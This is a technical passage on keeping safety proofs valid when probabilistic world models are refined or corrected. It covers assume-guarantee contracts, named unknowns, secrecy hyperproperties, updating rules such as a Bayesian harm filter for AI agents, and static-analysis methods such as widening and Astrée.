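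Turning closeness into refinement is often better. The developer enlarges each credal set in the old model to include every distribution within e of it. The new model then refines the enlarged one, so any limit proved for the enlarged model carries over unchanged. For the tank with rises of probability at most 1/4, the expected value of the certificate V(s) = 2ˢ⁻¹⁰ falls by at least an eighth at each step. That is about 0.00024 even at level 1, where V is smallest. An error of 0.0001 can raise the expected value by at most 0.0001, so it still falls at every step. The limit of 0.016 therefore holds however long the tank runs, and the error does not accumulate.

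The same idea can allow for errors in measured quantities. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, 2017) lets the coarse model differ from the original in both its outputs and its probabilities, but requires it to satisfy the specification with enough margin to cover both differences. For example, if the coarse model's water level can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the developer must prove that the modelled level stays at least 5 centimetres below the rim.

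### Replacing one component

Composition preserves the order if refining a component always refines the whole system. In that case, engineers who replace a pump in a waterworks need to recheck only the pump.

*Assume-guarantee contracts* have this property. A contract consists of two sets of behaviours, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours in A is also in G. For example, a pump may guarantee a level below 4.9 metres, assuming an inflow of at most 50 litres per second. A new pump that keeps the level below 4.5 metres at inflows up to 60 refines this contract. A pump that keeps the level below 4 metres, but only at inflows up to 40, does not.

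In general, a refined contract assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states this for contracts in *saturated* form, where G also includes every behaviour outside A. The composition of two such contracts is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂,  A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (everything outside G).

If we refine the first contract, G₁ can only shrink and A₁ can only grow. The combined G therefore shrinks or stays the same, and the combined A grows or stays the same, so the combined contract is refined too. Interface theories, which describe components by the inputs they accept and the outputs they may produce, follow the same principle of accepting more and producing less.

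Contracts can also specify what a missing part of a system must do. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses the *quotient* of two contracts to work out what an AI agent must require when it delegates part of a task. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the existing part, the quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part that ensures the whole system meets its contract. The missing part may rely on the system's assumptions and the existing part's guarantees. It must provide the system's guarantee and whatever the existing part assumes. For instance, if the existing part is a pump that needs electricity, the missing part must supply it.

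Capucci and Myers (2026), also funded by ARIA, extend this reasoning to machines with internal states in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. The certificate for a component requires that whenever the component's state is safe, its output meets the guarantee and, if its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.

The wiring between components also needs a certificate. It must show that the components' guarantees and the system's assumption together imply every component's assumption, and that the components' guarantees imply the system's guarantee. The whole system is then certified, even if the components form a loop, because outputs depend only on the current state. If all the states are safe now, all the guarantees hold. Together with the system's assumption, they imply every component's assumption, so all the states are safe at the next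 step.

An engineer who replaces a component with one that meets the same contract has to check only the new component. When a model is refined, a certificate for the coarse machine also works for the detailed one if a map from the detailed machine's states to the coarse machine's states preserves the dynamics. The framework covers partially observable Markov processes and systems of differential equations, but Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work.

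### Components that share an unknown

Components are harder to compose when they combine known odds with open choices. *noDice* (2026) explains that a programming language that combines the two naively may give the same three steps different meanings depending on whether the first two or the last two are grouped together. Requiring the sets of distributions to be convex fixes this. Sequential composition then also preserves the order, so refining any step refines the whole.

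Another problem with convex sets is that the order of two independent choices can change the result. Suppose half of all nights are wet, and a gate is open or closed with unknown odds. On a wet night the tank overflows if the gate is closed, and on a dry night it runs dry if the gate is open. If someone sets the gate without knowing the weather, the tank fails with probability 0.5, whatever the odds for the gate. A program that chooses the gate's position first and the weather second gives this answer. If we swap the two choices, the convex-set theory gives the range [0, 1] for the probability of failure, because it lets the gate's position depend on the weather.

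Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) prove in *Compositional imprecise probability* that this is not specific to convex sets. Suppose a language lets us reorder independent lines, delete unused ones, and move a line shared by both branches of a conditional to before the conditional. We can then move the gate's line into the wet and dry branches, rename one copy, and move both back out as two gates. No theory that allows all these steps can distinguish one gate from two.

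They solve this by naming each unknown. A program then denotes a function from the settings of its named unknowns to probability distributions, and varying the settings recovers the credal set. Both branches can refer to the same gate by name, and renaming one copy now changes the model. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composition with names never gives a larger credal set than composition with convex sets. For the gate, it gives 0.5 instead of [0, 1], so a specification that caps failure at 0.6 becomes provable. They also show that any coarser theory with the same rules of composition either treats different credal sets as equal or loses the connection between names and credal sets.

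In March 2024, participants in the workshop that Dalrymple summarised were still asking how to implement names and whether they would help in practice. Liell-Cock and Staton have since built a working language, described in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*. Its compiler rejects a program that draws the same named unknown twice along one path, unless the programmer renames one of the draws.

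Computing exact bounds for k unknowns takes 2ᵏ calculations. A faster method based on interval arithmetic is sound, but it can treat repeated uses of the same named unknown as separate unknowns. In one of the paper's examples, it gives bounds of [−5, 5] for a score whose expected value is exactly 0.

Names also complicate replacing components. Suppose the waterworks installs a separate gate for dry nights that is always open. On its own, this gate is more precise than the old one, whose probability of being open could be anything from 0 to 1. But the tank now fails on every dry night, as well as on wet nights when the old gate is closed, so the probability of failure ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the proven bound of 0.6 no longer holds. That bound could not have been proved in the convex-set theory, which already gave a range of 0 to 1 with the old gate.

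If the unknowns are named, the engineer can compare the gates while holding the shared unknown fixed. If the old gate is certainly closed, the replacement is still open. The old model ruled this out, so the replacement is not a refinement. Liell-Cock and Staton do not define this kind of order between programs with named unknowns, and they leave open how to combine names with the order on convex sets.

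## Guarantees that refinement or new evidence can break

An upper limit on the probability of harm carries over to a refined model because it applies to every distribution in the old one. Some other kinds of claims that developers want to prove can fail when the model becomes more precise, even if the new model is correct and the old proof was valid.

### Claims that something remains possible

Suppose the tank's pump has an emergency stop. When the operator presses the button, the model allows two outcomes. Either the pump stops, or the relay sticks and the pump keeps running. A developer proves from this model that the system can reach a stop, meaning that some run leads to one. An inspection then shows that the relay has corroded, and the revised model allows only the second outcome. The revised model is a refinement because it allows nothing that the old model ruled out, but the claim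 that the system can reach a stop is now false.

The claim was weak from the start, because if the model was an over-approximation, the run that reached a stop may have existed only in the model. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, discuss a similar requirement, that from every initial state some run terminates, even if others do not. They note that no requirement on individual runs is equivalent to this one, so one can only approximate it by requiring that every run terminates.

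A developer can make a similar change here and prove that, under every distribution in the model, the pump stops within ten seconds of the button press with probability at least 0.99. This claim still holds after refinement because removing distributions from the model cannot reduce the lowest probability. The claim could not be proved from the original model, which allowed the relay to stick with any probability.

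If the emergency stop is one of the controller's actions, alternating refinement and feedback refinement ensure that the controller can always press the button, but only the lower limit of 0.99 shows that pressing it works.

### Secrets

Suppose a public display at the waterworks shows 0 or 1, and a secret bit *h* records whether guards are on site. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or *h*, with unspecified probabilities. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever *h* is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A refinement can remove the first two options so that the system always outputs *h*, and anyone who reads the display then learns the secret.

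This is the *refinement paradox*, which the computer scientist Jeremy Jacob drew attention to around 1990. Morgan gives an even shorter example, in which observers can see *v* but not *h*, and the instruction "choose any value for *v*" is refined to "set *v* to *h*". Observers learn nothing about *h* under the original instruction, but after the refinement they can read its value from *v*. A programmer who leaves a choice open usually means that any option will do, but some options can reveal a secret if someone sees the result.

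Clarkson and Schneider worked out which requirements have this problem. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. "The tank never overflows" is a trace property. Refinement always preserves trace properties because it only removes traces, which cannot introduce an unacceptable one.

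A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of traces. It can therefore restrict how different traces relate to each other. Refinement preserves a hyperproperty exactly when it is closed under subsets, meaning that if it accepts a system, it also accepts every system formed from a subset of that system's traces.

*Observational determinism* is a secrecy requirement that passes this test. It requires that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start look the same throughout. If this holds for every pair of runs, it still holds for the pairs that remain after a refinement. *Generalized noninterference* does not pass. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second, so that public events never reveal which secret inputs occurred. A refinement can delete the third run and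 keep the other two.

Refinement can also break guarantees that don't involve secrets, such as a limit on average response time. Suppose a service has two possible runs, which take 0.2 and 1.4 seconds, and the average over its possible runs must be at most 1 second. The average is 0.8 seconds, but if a refinement removes the fast run, it rises to 1.4. The developer can avoid this by modelling the probability of each run and proving that the expected response time is at most 1 second under every distribution.

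Probabilities also help with the display, because the developer can require its output to be statistically independent of *h* under every distribution in the model. The system with three options fails this requirement because its model includes the distribution that always outputs *h*. A system with known probabilities can still leak *h*. If each of the three options has probability 1/3, an observer who guesses that *h* equals the output is right two thirds of the time instead of half. The original policy doesn't detect this leak because it depends only on which outputs are possible.

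If the model has no probabilities, the developer can require observational determinism. The developer can prove it by running two copies of the model side by side and showing that copies that start with the same public state never display different outputs. This turns the requirement into an ordinary trace property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works with *k* copies for every hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most *k* finite traces. The number of states to check grows quickly, since two copies of a model with a million states have a trillion joint states. Observational determinism also forbids harmless public variation, such as variation in the order in which a scheduler runs tasks, even when that order is unrelated to any secret.

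Another option is to restrict what counts as a refinement. *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* (Alur, Černý and Zdancewic) defines a stricter relation under which an implementation may leak a secret only if the specification leaks it too. "Always output *h*" then no longer refines the system with three options. A team that uses this relation for secrets and the ordinary one for overflow has to record which relation each proof depends on.

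### Harm compared with doing nothing

A tank may overflow whatever the AI system does, and rejecting the system for an overflow that would have happened anyway would be unreasonable. ARIA's 2026 thesis therefore mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The probability of harm when the system acts and the probability when it does nothing have to come from the same candidate model.

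Suppose the evidence leaves two candidates:

| | Harm if the system acts | Harm if it does nothing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Upper bounds, taken separately | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the first model is correct, the system adds 0.04 to the risk. A developer who computes the upper bound for each choice and then subtracts would conclude that it adds none, because both upper bounds come from the second model. If new evidence rules out the second model, the same calculation gives 0.04, so the refinement has raised what was supposed to be an upper limit on the added risk.

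Calculating the increase in each model and taking the larger gives a sound bound of 0.04. This bound also covers mixtures of the two models, because the increase under a mixture is a weighted average of the two increases. Subtracting the lower bound for doing nothing from the upper bound for acting is also sound, but it gives a looser bound of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Both bounds still hold after refinement, but only the first is tight enough to prove that the action meets a specification allowing an increase of at most 0.05.

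The same mistake is possible with ratios. Acting multiplies the risk by 5 in the first model and by 1 in the second, but the ratio of the separate upper bounds is 1. The cautious ratio, which divides the upper bound on risk with acting by the lower bound without acting, is 10.

A world model with a separate set of distributions for each state and action can record that acting leads to harm with probability 0.05 to 0.10 and doing nothing with probability 0.01 to 0.10, but not which values go together. It therefore allows 0.10 for acting and 0.01 for doing nothing, so no sound method can prove a limit below 0.09 on how much acting raises the probability of harm. If the low values go together and the high values go together, the limit is 0.04. To prove this, the modeller has to name the unknown that both choices share (for example, whether a dam upstream is open), as in Liell-Cock and Staton's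 language.

An increase of 0 also does not rule out harm caused by the system. In the second model, acting might make no difference on any day, or it might cause a flood on 10% of days and prevent one on a different 10%. If the specification limits the probability of a flood that would not have happened otherwise, the sound bound for the second model is 0.10, unless the model also describes what would happen on the same day under both choices.

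Finally, "doing nothing" needs a fixed meaning. Switching the pump off and leaving it at its current setting can carry very different risks, so a proof that uses one as the baseline does not cover the other.

### Learning from an observation

The new evidence considered so far rules out some of the distributions in a model. An operator may instead learn something about a particular day, such as that the tank will not be dry. Model A puts the probability of overflow in [0.01, 0.05] and does not specify how the remaining probability is divided between dry and normal.

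*Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grove and Halpern, 2009) discusses two ways to use this information. *Constraining* keeps only the distributions that gave the observation probability 1. For model A, these are the distributions in which the tank is never dry, and overflow still has a probability in [0.01, 0.05]. *Conditioning* drops the distributions that gave the observation probability 0 and updates the rest by the usual rule of probability. This widens the interval to [0.01, 1], because model A includes a distribution with probability 0.95 for dry, 0.05 for overflow and 0 for normal, and excluding dry makes overflow certain.

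Constraining a model merges it with the statement "the tank is never dry", so the result is a refinement and the old limits still hold. This is appropriate if the operator has learned a general fact, such as that a new supply pipe keeps the tank from running dry. An observation about one day calls for conditioning instead. The limit of 0.05 then no longer applies, because it was for days about which nobody had further information.

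Grove and Halpern prove that conditioning and constraining are the only rules that satisfy six postulates, one of which they consider arguably too strong. Another postulate says that updating a set must give the set of its updated members. Any rule with this property preserves the order, because if K′ lies inside K, every updated member of K′ is also an updated member of K. For example, A′ puts overflow in [0.02, 0.03], and conditioning it on "not dry" gives [0.02, 1], which lies inside [0.01, 1].

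A limit on the risk after a particular observation therefore still holds for that observation in a refined model. For the limit to be meaningful, the refined model must still contain a distribution that gives the observation a positive probability. Otherwise the updated set is empty and every claim about it is trivially true, as with a failed merge.

Sometimes an interval widens whatever the observation turns out to be. This is *dilation*, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied in 1993. Let *H* be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let *G* be an independent event with an unknown probability *p*. Someone then reports whether *H* and *G* agree, meaning that both happened or neither did. The probability that they agree is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2 = 1/2, so

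P(*H* given that they agree) = (*p*/2) / (1/2) = *p*,

P(*H* given that they disagree) = ((1 − *p*)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − *p*.

Since *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval [0, 1]. If the tank overflows on heads, a limit of 0.6 on the probability of overflow holds before the report and fails after it.

No single distribution behaves this way, because under each one the risks after the two possible reports average to 0.5. The two upper bounds come from different distributions, *p* = 1 after "agree" and *p* = 0 after "disagree".

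Philosophers disagree about whether dilation is a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger White argued that someone who knows that their interval for *H* will be [0, 1] whatever they learn should have that interval now. The encyclopedia replies that the two reports lead to different sets of distributions, even though the intervals for *H* are the same. After the report "agree", for example, every remaining distribution gives agreement a probability of 1.

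Dilation can still make information unwelcome. Someone who values bets by their lowest expected payoff across a set of distributions would pay up to 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, but nothing after hearing either report. They might therefore prefer not to hear the report, whereas someone with a single distribution never expects to lose from free information.

A safety proof can avoid this problem by stating what the system will know when the limit applies. The limit of 0.6 remains valid if the developer fixes a plan in advance and cares about its overall risk. If the limit must hold at the moment of action, the developer has to prove it for every report that could arrive. The calculation also shows that measuring *p* could help, because evidence that *p* lies in [0.4, 0.6] would keep the probability of heads in that interval after either report, and the limit would hold.

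### Rules that discard unlikely distributions

Conditioning every distribution can also prevent learning. Suppose a sensor reading is 99 times as likely if a valve is broken as if it works. If the initial probability that the valve is broken can be anything in [0, 1], the range is still [0, 1] after the reading, because conditioning never changes a probability of 0 or 1. Starting from [0.01, 0.99] gives about [0.5, 0.9999], which is more useful but still wide.

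Such results can make modellers want to discard distributions that fitted the evidence badly. *Quantile-Filtered Bayesian Learning for the Correlation Class* (Held, 2007) proposed a filter of this kind because conditioning every distribution often gave counter-intuitively uninformative results. The stricter *maximum likelihood rule* keeps and conditions only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability.

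Rules like this do not always preserve the order. Suppose a model consists of two distributions and their mixtures. The first assigns today's gauge reading a probability of 0.9 and overflow after that reading a probability of 0.01. The second assigns them 0.5 and 0.2. The maximum likelihood rule keeps only the first, so the upper bound on the risk is 0.01. If other records then rule out everything except the second distribution, the model becomes more precise, but the upper bound under the same rule rises to 0.2. Conditioning every distribution would give a risk of [0.01, 0.2] before the refinement and 0.2 after it.

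*Dempster's rule* and the *geometric rule* are two other ways of updating imprecise probabilities. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the same evidence can widen an interval under one of these rules and narrow it under the other.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. The filter ranks theories of the world by current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest risk that any remaining theory assigns to the action.

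Suppose α is 0.1 and there are two theories. The first has probability 0.93 and puts the risk at 0.01. The second has probability 0.07 and puts the risk at 0.3. The filter drops the second theory, because 0.07 is less than 0.1 × 1, and the bound is 0.01. If an engineer then rules out the first theory, the second returns with probability 1 and the bound rises to 0.3.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on the order. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory passes the filter at every step, and the bound on harm is correct. If the second theory started with a probability of 0.2, the developer needs α below 0.01 to be 95% sure of keeping it if it is true. Its probability of 0.07 is then high enough to pass the filter, and the bound is 0.3 from the beginning.

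A small α has another advantage. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system's sensors record harm, and the data cannot distinguish the two while the sensors work. If the filter keeps both theories, and tampering is harm under the first, the bound also covers actions that would disable the sensors.

Making the filter safer also makes it more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The filter rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rarely rejected any and explosions were frequent.

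A developer who uses a filter should therefore keep the discarded theories and recompute the bound from the full list after every revision. If a proof has to stay valid after a revision, it should use the highest risk over all the theories.

### When the old model was wrong

A refinement removes possibilities, while a *correction* adds at least one that the old model had ruled out. Suppose years of records show that the tank overflows on about 8% of days, and the engineer replaces A's interval of [0.01, 0.05] with [0.07, 0.09]. The new interval is narrower, but it does not refine the old one, and the proof that overflow has probability at most 0.06 no longer applies. Intersecting the two intervals to save the proof would give an empty model.

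Grove and Halpern mention a similar distinction in the theory of belief change, where *expansion* means adding information that is consistent with earlier beliefs. Merging consistent models corresponds to expansion, while making a correction requires giving up some earlier information first.

More data cannot lead a model to the truth if the truth was never among its possibilities. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees require the true theory to have a positive initial probability. If it is missing, and the data are independent draws from an unchanging source, the probability concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. For example, if the true overflow rate is 0.08 and the only theories are 0.01 and 0.05, the system would become almost certain of 0.05, a limit that is too low. Comparing observations with the model while the system runs can reveal such errors, but someone still has to supply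 a better model.

A correction may leave some proofs valid. The transfer theorem depends only on how the two models compare for the actions that the policy takes in the states it can reach. If the engineer corrects the entry for running the pump at full speed in a storm, a proof about a policy that never does this still holds. Version control should therefore record whether each change is a refinement or a correction, and which entries it affects, so that the developers know which proofs to recheck.

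In the following table, the policy and the definition of harm stay the same. In every row except the last, the new model refines the old one.

| Claim proved from the old model | Does it transfer? | Remedy or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has probability at most *t* under every distribution | Yes | |
| A good outcome has probability at least *t* under every distribution | Yes | |
| Some run reaches an emergency stop | No | Prove a lower limit on the probability of stopping |
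| Every run has a given trace property | Yes | |
| Runs that look alike to the public at the start look alike throughout | Yes | |
| The possible outputs do not depend on a secret | No | Require observational determinism, or use a refinement relation that preserves secrecy |
| The average over all possible runs is at most *t* | No | Limit the expected value under every distribution |
| Acting adds at most *t* to the risk, checked model by model | Yes | Both risks must come from the same model |
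| Acting adds at most *t*, from the difference of two upper bounds | No | Check model by model, or subtract the lower bound for doing nothing |
| Harm has probability at most *t* after a given observation, conditioning every distribution | Yes | The observation must still be possible in the new model |
| The same limit, using a rule that discards unlikely distributions | No | Recompute from the full set |
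| Any of these claims, after a correction | No | Check again wherever the new model allows something the old one ruled out |

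## How static analyzers work without best approximations

A safety proof about a coarse model carries over to a detailed model if the coarse model covers everything the detailed model allows. The coarse model does not have to be the best possible one, which may not exist or may take too long to compute. Static analyzers have worked without best approximations for decades, on programs of up to a million lines, and their orderings need much less structure than a textbook lattice has.

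### When no description is best

For the tank with two kinds of flood, α(K′) was the most precise coarse model that covers K′. A Galois connection guarantees such a best abstraction for every set. It also determines the best *abstract transformer* for each step of a program, meaning the most precise sound way to carry out the step on coarse descriptions. If *f* applies the exact step to every member of a set, the best transformer is

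α ∘ *f* ∘ γ,

which lists everything the description covers, applies the step to each member and abstracts the results. For the interval [3, 5] and the step "double it", the list is 3, 4 and 5, the results are 6, 8 and 10, and the best interval is [6, 10].

This formula is rarely practical to compute. *Nice to Meet You* (Peng, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the work grows exponentially with the number of bits in the integers, and an interval of 64-bit integers can have 2⁶⁴ members. Programmers therefore write shortcuts, such as doubling only the interval's two ends, and each needs its own argument for soundness.

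An analyzer can also lose precision by chaining best transformers, as *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* (2026) notes. Suppose a program takes a whole number from 0 to 3, doubles it, and then takes the remainder on division by 2. The remainder is always 0. The best interval after doubling is [0, 6], but this includes odd numbers, so the best transformer for the remainder step gives [0, 1]. A best transformer for the two steps combined would give [0, 0].

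In some notations, the best abstraction doesn't exist. In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced an analysis that describes the values of variables by convex polyhedra, which are polygons when there are two variables. A disc has no best (smallest) polygon around it, an example that *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2010) traces back to Euclid. Every polygon that contains the disc has corners outside it, and cutting off a corner along a tangent gives a smaller polygon that still contains the disc. The tightest square has 27% more area than the disc, the tightest regular octagon 5.5% more, and the tightest regular 16-sided polygon 1.3% more.

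Credal sets can also lack a best approximation. Statisticians who estimate the probabilities of dry, normal and overflow from records often report an elliptical region of plausible values. If the modeller's software accepts only finitely many linear constraints, the modeller has to draw a polygon around the ellipse, and a tighter polygon always exists. Any enclosing polygon is sound, so the modeller only has to decide when the fit is good enough.

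Machine integers cause a different difficulty. With four bits, a computer counts from 0 to 15 and then returns to 0, so the numbers form a circle. Subtracting 1 from each of 0, 1 and 2 gives 15, 0 and 1, and the only ordinary interval that contains all three results is [0, 15]. A *wrapped interval* is an arc of the circle, so it can contain only 15, 0 and 1.

But some sets have two equally good arcs. The set {0, 8} fits in both the arc from 0 up to 8 and the arc from 8 through 15 to 0. Each arc has nine values, and neither contains the other. World models can also contain circular quantities, such as compass bearings and hours of the day. If a storm may come from due north or due south, the arc through east and the arc through west describe its direction equally well.

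An analyzer can choose between incomparable descriptions by size. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) measures the precision of several kinds of description by model counting, which computes how many concrete cases satisfy a formula. These counts help in choosing a notation, but they can't replace the precision order, because proofs about a larger description carry over to a smaller one only if the smaller one lies inside the larger.

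### Analysis without proper joins

*Abstract Interpretation over Non-Lattice Abstract Domains* (Gange, Navas and colleagues, 2013) studies analyzers that use descriptions like these arcs. Instead of a join, these analyzers use a *quasi-join*, which returns a cover that contains no smaller cover. The result is always sound, but Gange and colleagues prove that if some pair of descriptions has no least cover, then for every quasi-join, the result can depend on the order in which the analyzer combines descriptions, and enlarging an input can give a result that no longer contains the earlier one.

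The first defect appears when the analyzer joins the arcs from 13 round to 2, from 6 to 10, and from 3 to 5. If it starts with the first two, it leaves out the larger gap between them, 3 to 5, and gets the arc from 6 round to 2. The third arc fills that gap, so the result is the whole circle. If it starts with the last two, it gets the arc from 3 to 10, and adding the first arc gives the arc from 13 round to 10, which excludes 11 and 12. If 11 is a forbidden value, the analyzer raises an alarm with the first order and proves the program safe with the second.

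For arcs, the remedy is to sort the whole collection and leave out the largest gap at the end, which takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* arcs. In some other notations, no sequence of pairwise joins finds a minimal cover. For example, a maintenance log might have terms for each of six faulty valves, for any group of three, and for "any valve". A pairwise join has to choose one group of three for each pair of valves. There are 20 groups but only 15 pairs, so it leaves out at least five groups. If the analyzer needs to describe the valves in one of those five, joining the first two gives a different group, and adding the third gives "any valve". Designers of such notations need to write a separate operation for joining whole collections.

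The second defect can keep an analysis from finishing. In an example adapted from Gange and colleagues, a four-bit counter starts at 0 and a loop adds 8 each round, so the counter only holds 0 or 8. At the start of each round, the analyzer joins the initial value with the result of the previous round. For the values 0 and 8, its quasi-join happens to return the arc from 0 to 8.

| Round | Arc at the start | Arc after adding 8 |
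|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 to 8 | 8 to 0 |
| 3 | 8 to 0 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 8 to 0 |

In round 3, the arc from 8 to 0 already contains the initial value, so the quasi-join returns it unchanged. The same happens with the other arc in round 4, and the analysis alternates between the two arcs forever.

Every description in such a cycle is still sound. Gange and colleagues prove this using the values that all the descriptions in the cycle share, which include the initial value. One round of the loop takes a shared value into the next description, whichever description we start from, so the new value is also shared. The program therefore only reaches shared values, which here are exactly 0 and 8.

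An analyzer can use this result by detecting cycles and returning the smallest description in the cycle. It could also join each new description with the previous one, so that the results grow until they stop changing, but for the counter this gives the whole circle. If the notation has too many descriptions to wait for a cycle, the analyzer can apply widening. It must then widen at every subsequent step, because ordinary steps in between could undo the progress.

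Intersections require more caution, because returning the largest arc inside an intersection can be unsound. The arcs from 0 to 8 and from 8 to 0 share only the values 0 and 8. The largest arcs inside that intersection are the single values 0 and 8, so an analyzer that returned either one would lose a real possibility. It must instead return an arc that contains both values, such as one of the original arcs. Similarly, merging world models in a restricted notation must produce a result that includes everything both models allow, as the table with [0, 0.5] in every cell did for rain and pump failure.

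### Widening, and why a better input can give a worse answer

An analysis can run forever even with ordinary intervals, which do have least covers. Suppose a tank starts with 1 centimetre of water and a pump adds 2 centimetres every minute without stopping. The analyzer computes an interval for the level at the start of each minute. It begins with [1, 1], extends this to [1, 3] after one minute and to [1, 5] after two, and never finishes.

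Widening compares the old interval with the new one and gives up on any end that has moved outward. In the version that Bertrane and colleagues describe, widening [*a*, *b*] by [*c*, *d*] gives an interval with these ends:

- The lower end is *a* if *c* ≥ *a*, and −∞ otherwise.
- The upper end is *b* if *d* ≤ *b*, and +∞ otherwise.

For the tank, the analyzer first compares [1, 1] with [1, 3]. The upper end has increased, so the analyzer replaces it with ∞, which gives [1, ∞). Another minute starting from [1, ∞) adds no values, so the analysis stops.

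Suppose the pump now switches off once the level reaches 100 centimetres. Widening still gives [1, ∞) for the levels at which the pump starts another minute, but the analyzer can improve this by going through the loop again. The pump starts another minute only if the level is below 100, and levels are whole numbers, so the interval shrinks to [1, 99]. This downward pass is called *narrowing*. Its simplest form replaces only infinite ends, which ensures that it also stops. One more minute of pumping takes [1, 99] to [3, 101], and since the pump stops only at 100 or above, the final level lies in [100, 101].

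Unlike the safety limits of the transfer theorem, the result of widening can become less precise when the input becomes more precise. For example, [0, 1] is more precise than [0, 2], but widening [0, 1] by [0, 2] gives [0, ∞) because the upper end moved, while widening [0, 2] by [0, 2] gives [0, 2].

A small program shows how this can lose a proof. Each day, a pump adds 1 metre of water to a tank if the level is below 2 metres, and otherwise does nothing. Levels are whole metres. In the first model, the starting level is in [0, 2]. A day later it is still in [0, 2], so the analysis stops there and proves that the tank never exceeds 2 metres. A survey then shows that the starting level is in [0, 1]. After one day the interval is [0, 2], and because the upper end has moved, widening gives [0, ∞). Narrowing can't bring the upper end back down, because the program leaves every level of 2 metres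 or more unchanged.

The refined model is as safe as before, but a developer who reran the analyzer would no longer find a proof. The developer can instead keep the old invariant and check it against the new model. The starting levels [0, 1] lie inside [0, 2], and any level in [0, 2] is still in [0, 2] a day later, so the limit holds. If a new analysis finds another sound bound, the developer can intersect the two. World-model tools should therefore store the invariants from earlier proofs instead of only recording that a proof succeeded.

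Designers can also make widening less drastic, commonly by supplying a list of *thresholds*, such as 2, 5 and 10 metres, and moving an unstable end of an interval only to the next threshold. With 2 on the list, widening [0, 1] by [0, 2] gives [0, 2]. More thresholds can give tighter results but take more rounds. Widening is still not order-preserving in general, so the old invariants remain worth keeping.

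### Astrée

*Astrée* is a static analyzer for control software written in C. Bertrane and colleagues report that, starting in 2001, it was used on two families of flight-control programs for Airbus commercial aircraft. A typical program had about 10,000 global variables and between 100,000 and a million lines of code. Every 10 milliseconds, it read sensors, updated its state and sent commands to actuators, during flights of up to 10 hours.

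Astrée proved that these programs had no runtime errors, such as divisions by zero, arithmetic overflows and invalid memory accesses. The analysis took between 2 and 53 hours on a single processor core and raised no false alarms. It did not prove that the aircraft would fly safely, because it assumed fixed ranges for the inputs instead of modeling how commands affect later sensor readings. Still, the results show that sound over-approximations of very large systems can be precise enough to use.

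The analyzer combines dozens of kinds of description, called *abstract domains*, because no single one was precise and fast enough. Intervals are fast to compute but treat each variable separately. The *octagon* domain also records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. For example, a loop might run 1,000 times, with a counter *i* that rises by 1 each time and a variable *x* that may rise by 1 or return to 0. Interval analysis finds only that *x* is at least 0. Octagon analysis finds that *x* never exceeds *i*, so *x* is at most 1,000.

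The memory required for octagons grows with the square of the number of variables, and the time grows with the cube, which is a trillion for 10,000 variables. Astrée therefore groups variables that appear together in calculations into small packs and relates only variables in the same pack. Time and memory then grow in proportion to the size of the program. A modeller of a waterworks could do the same by recording joint constraints for a pump and its power supply, but only separate intervals for equipment at opposite ends of the site. Leaving out a constraint makes the model coarser but keeps it sound.

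Other domains are designed for particular calculations. Flight software uses digital filters to smooth sensor readings, and the natural bounds on a common type of filter form an ellipse. A polygon with many sides could enclose the ellipse, but finding suitable sides is almost as hard as finding the ellipse, so Astrée's designers added ellipses to the notation.

They also added a domain for errors that accumulate slowly. A loop that runs 100 times per second for 10 hours runs 3.6 million times in total. If rounding can enlarge a variable by one part in 10 million each time, the variable grows by a factor of at most 1.0000001^3,600,000, or about 1.43, which is small enough to rule out an overflow.

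The domains exchange results during the analysis, a process called *reduction*. If one domain shows that a number lies in [0, 100] and another shows that it is odd, reduction shrinks the interval to [1, 99]. For the pump that stops at 100 centimetres, the interval domain gave a final level of 100 or 101. The level starts at 1 and rises by 2 at a time, so it is always odd, and reduction leaves only 101. Merging two descriptions of the same quantity in this way is sound because each covers every value the quantity can take.

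Reduction can interfere with widening, however. Bertrane and colleagues warn that if an analyzer tightens every widened result, even by intersecting it with the same fixed description each time, the analysis may never stop. They avoid this by splitting each description into parts whose values are totally ordered, such as the two ends of an interval, and widening each part separately. They also forbid circular reductions, in which two parts tighten each other. World-model software that merges new constraints while still searching for an invariant would need similar rules.

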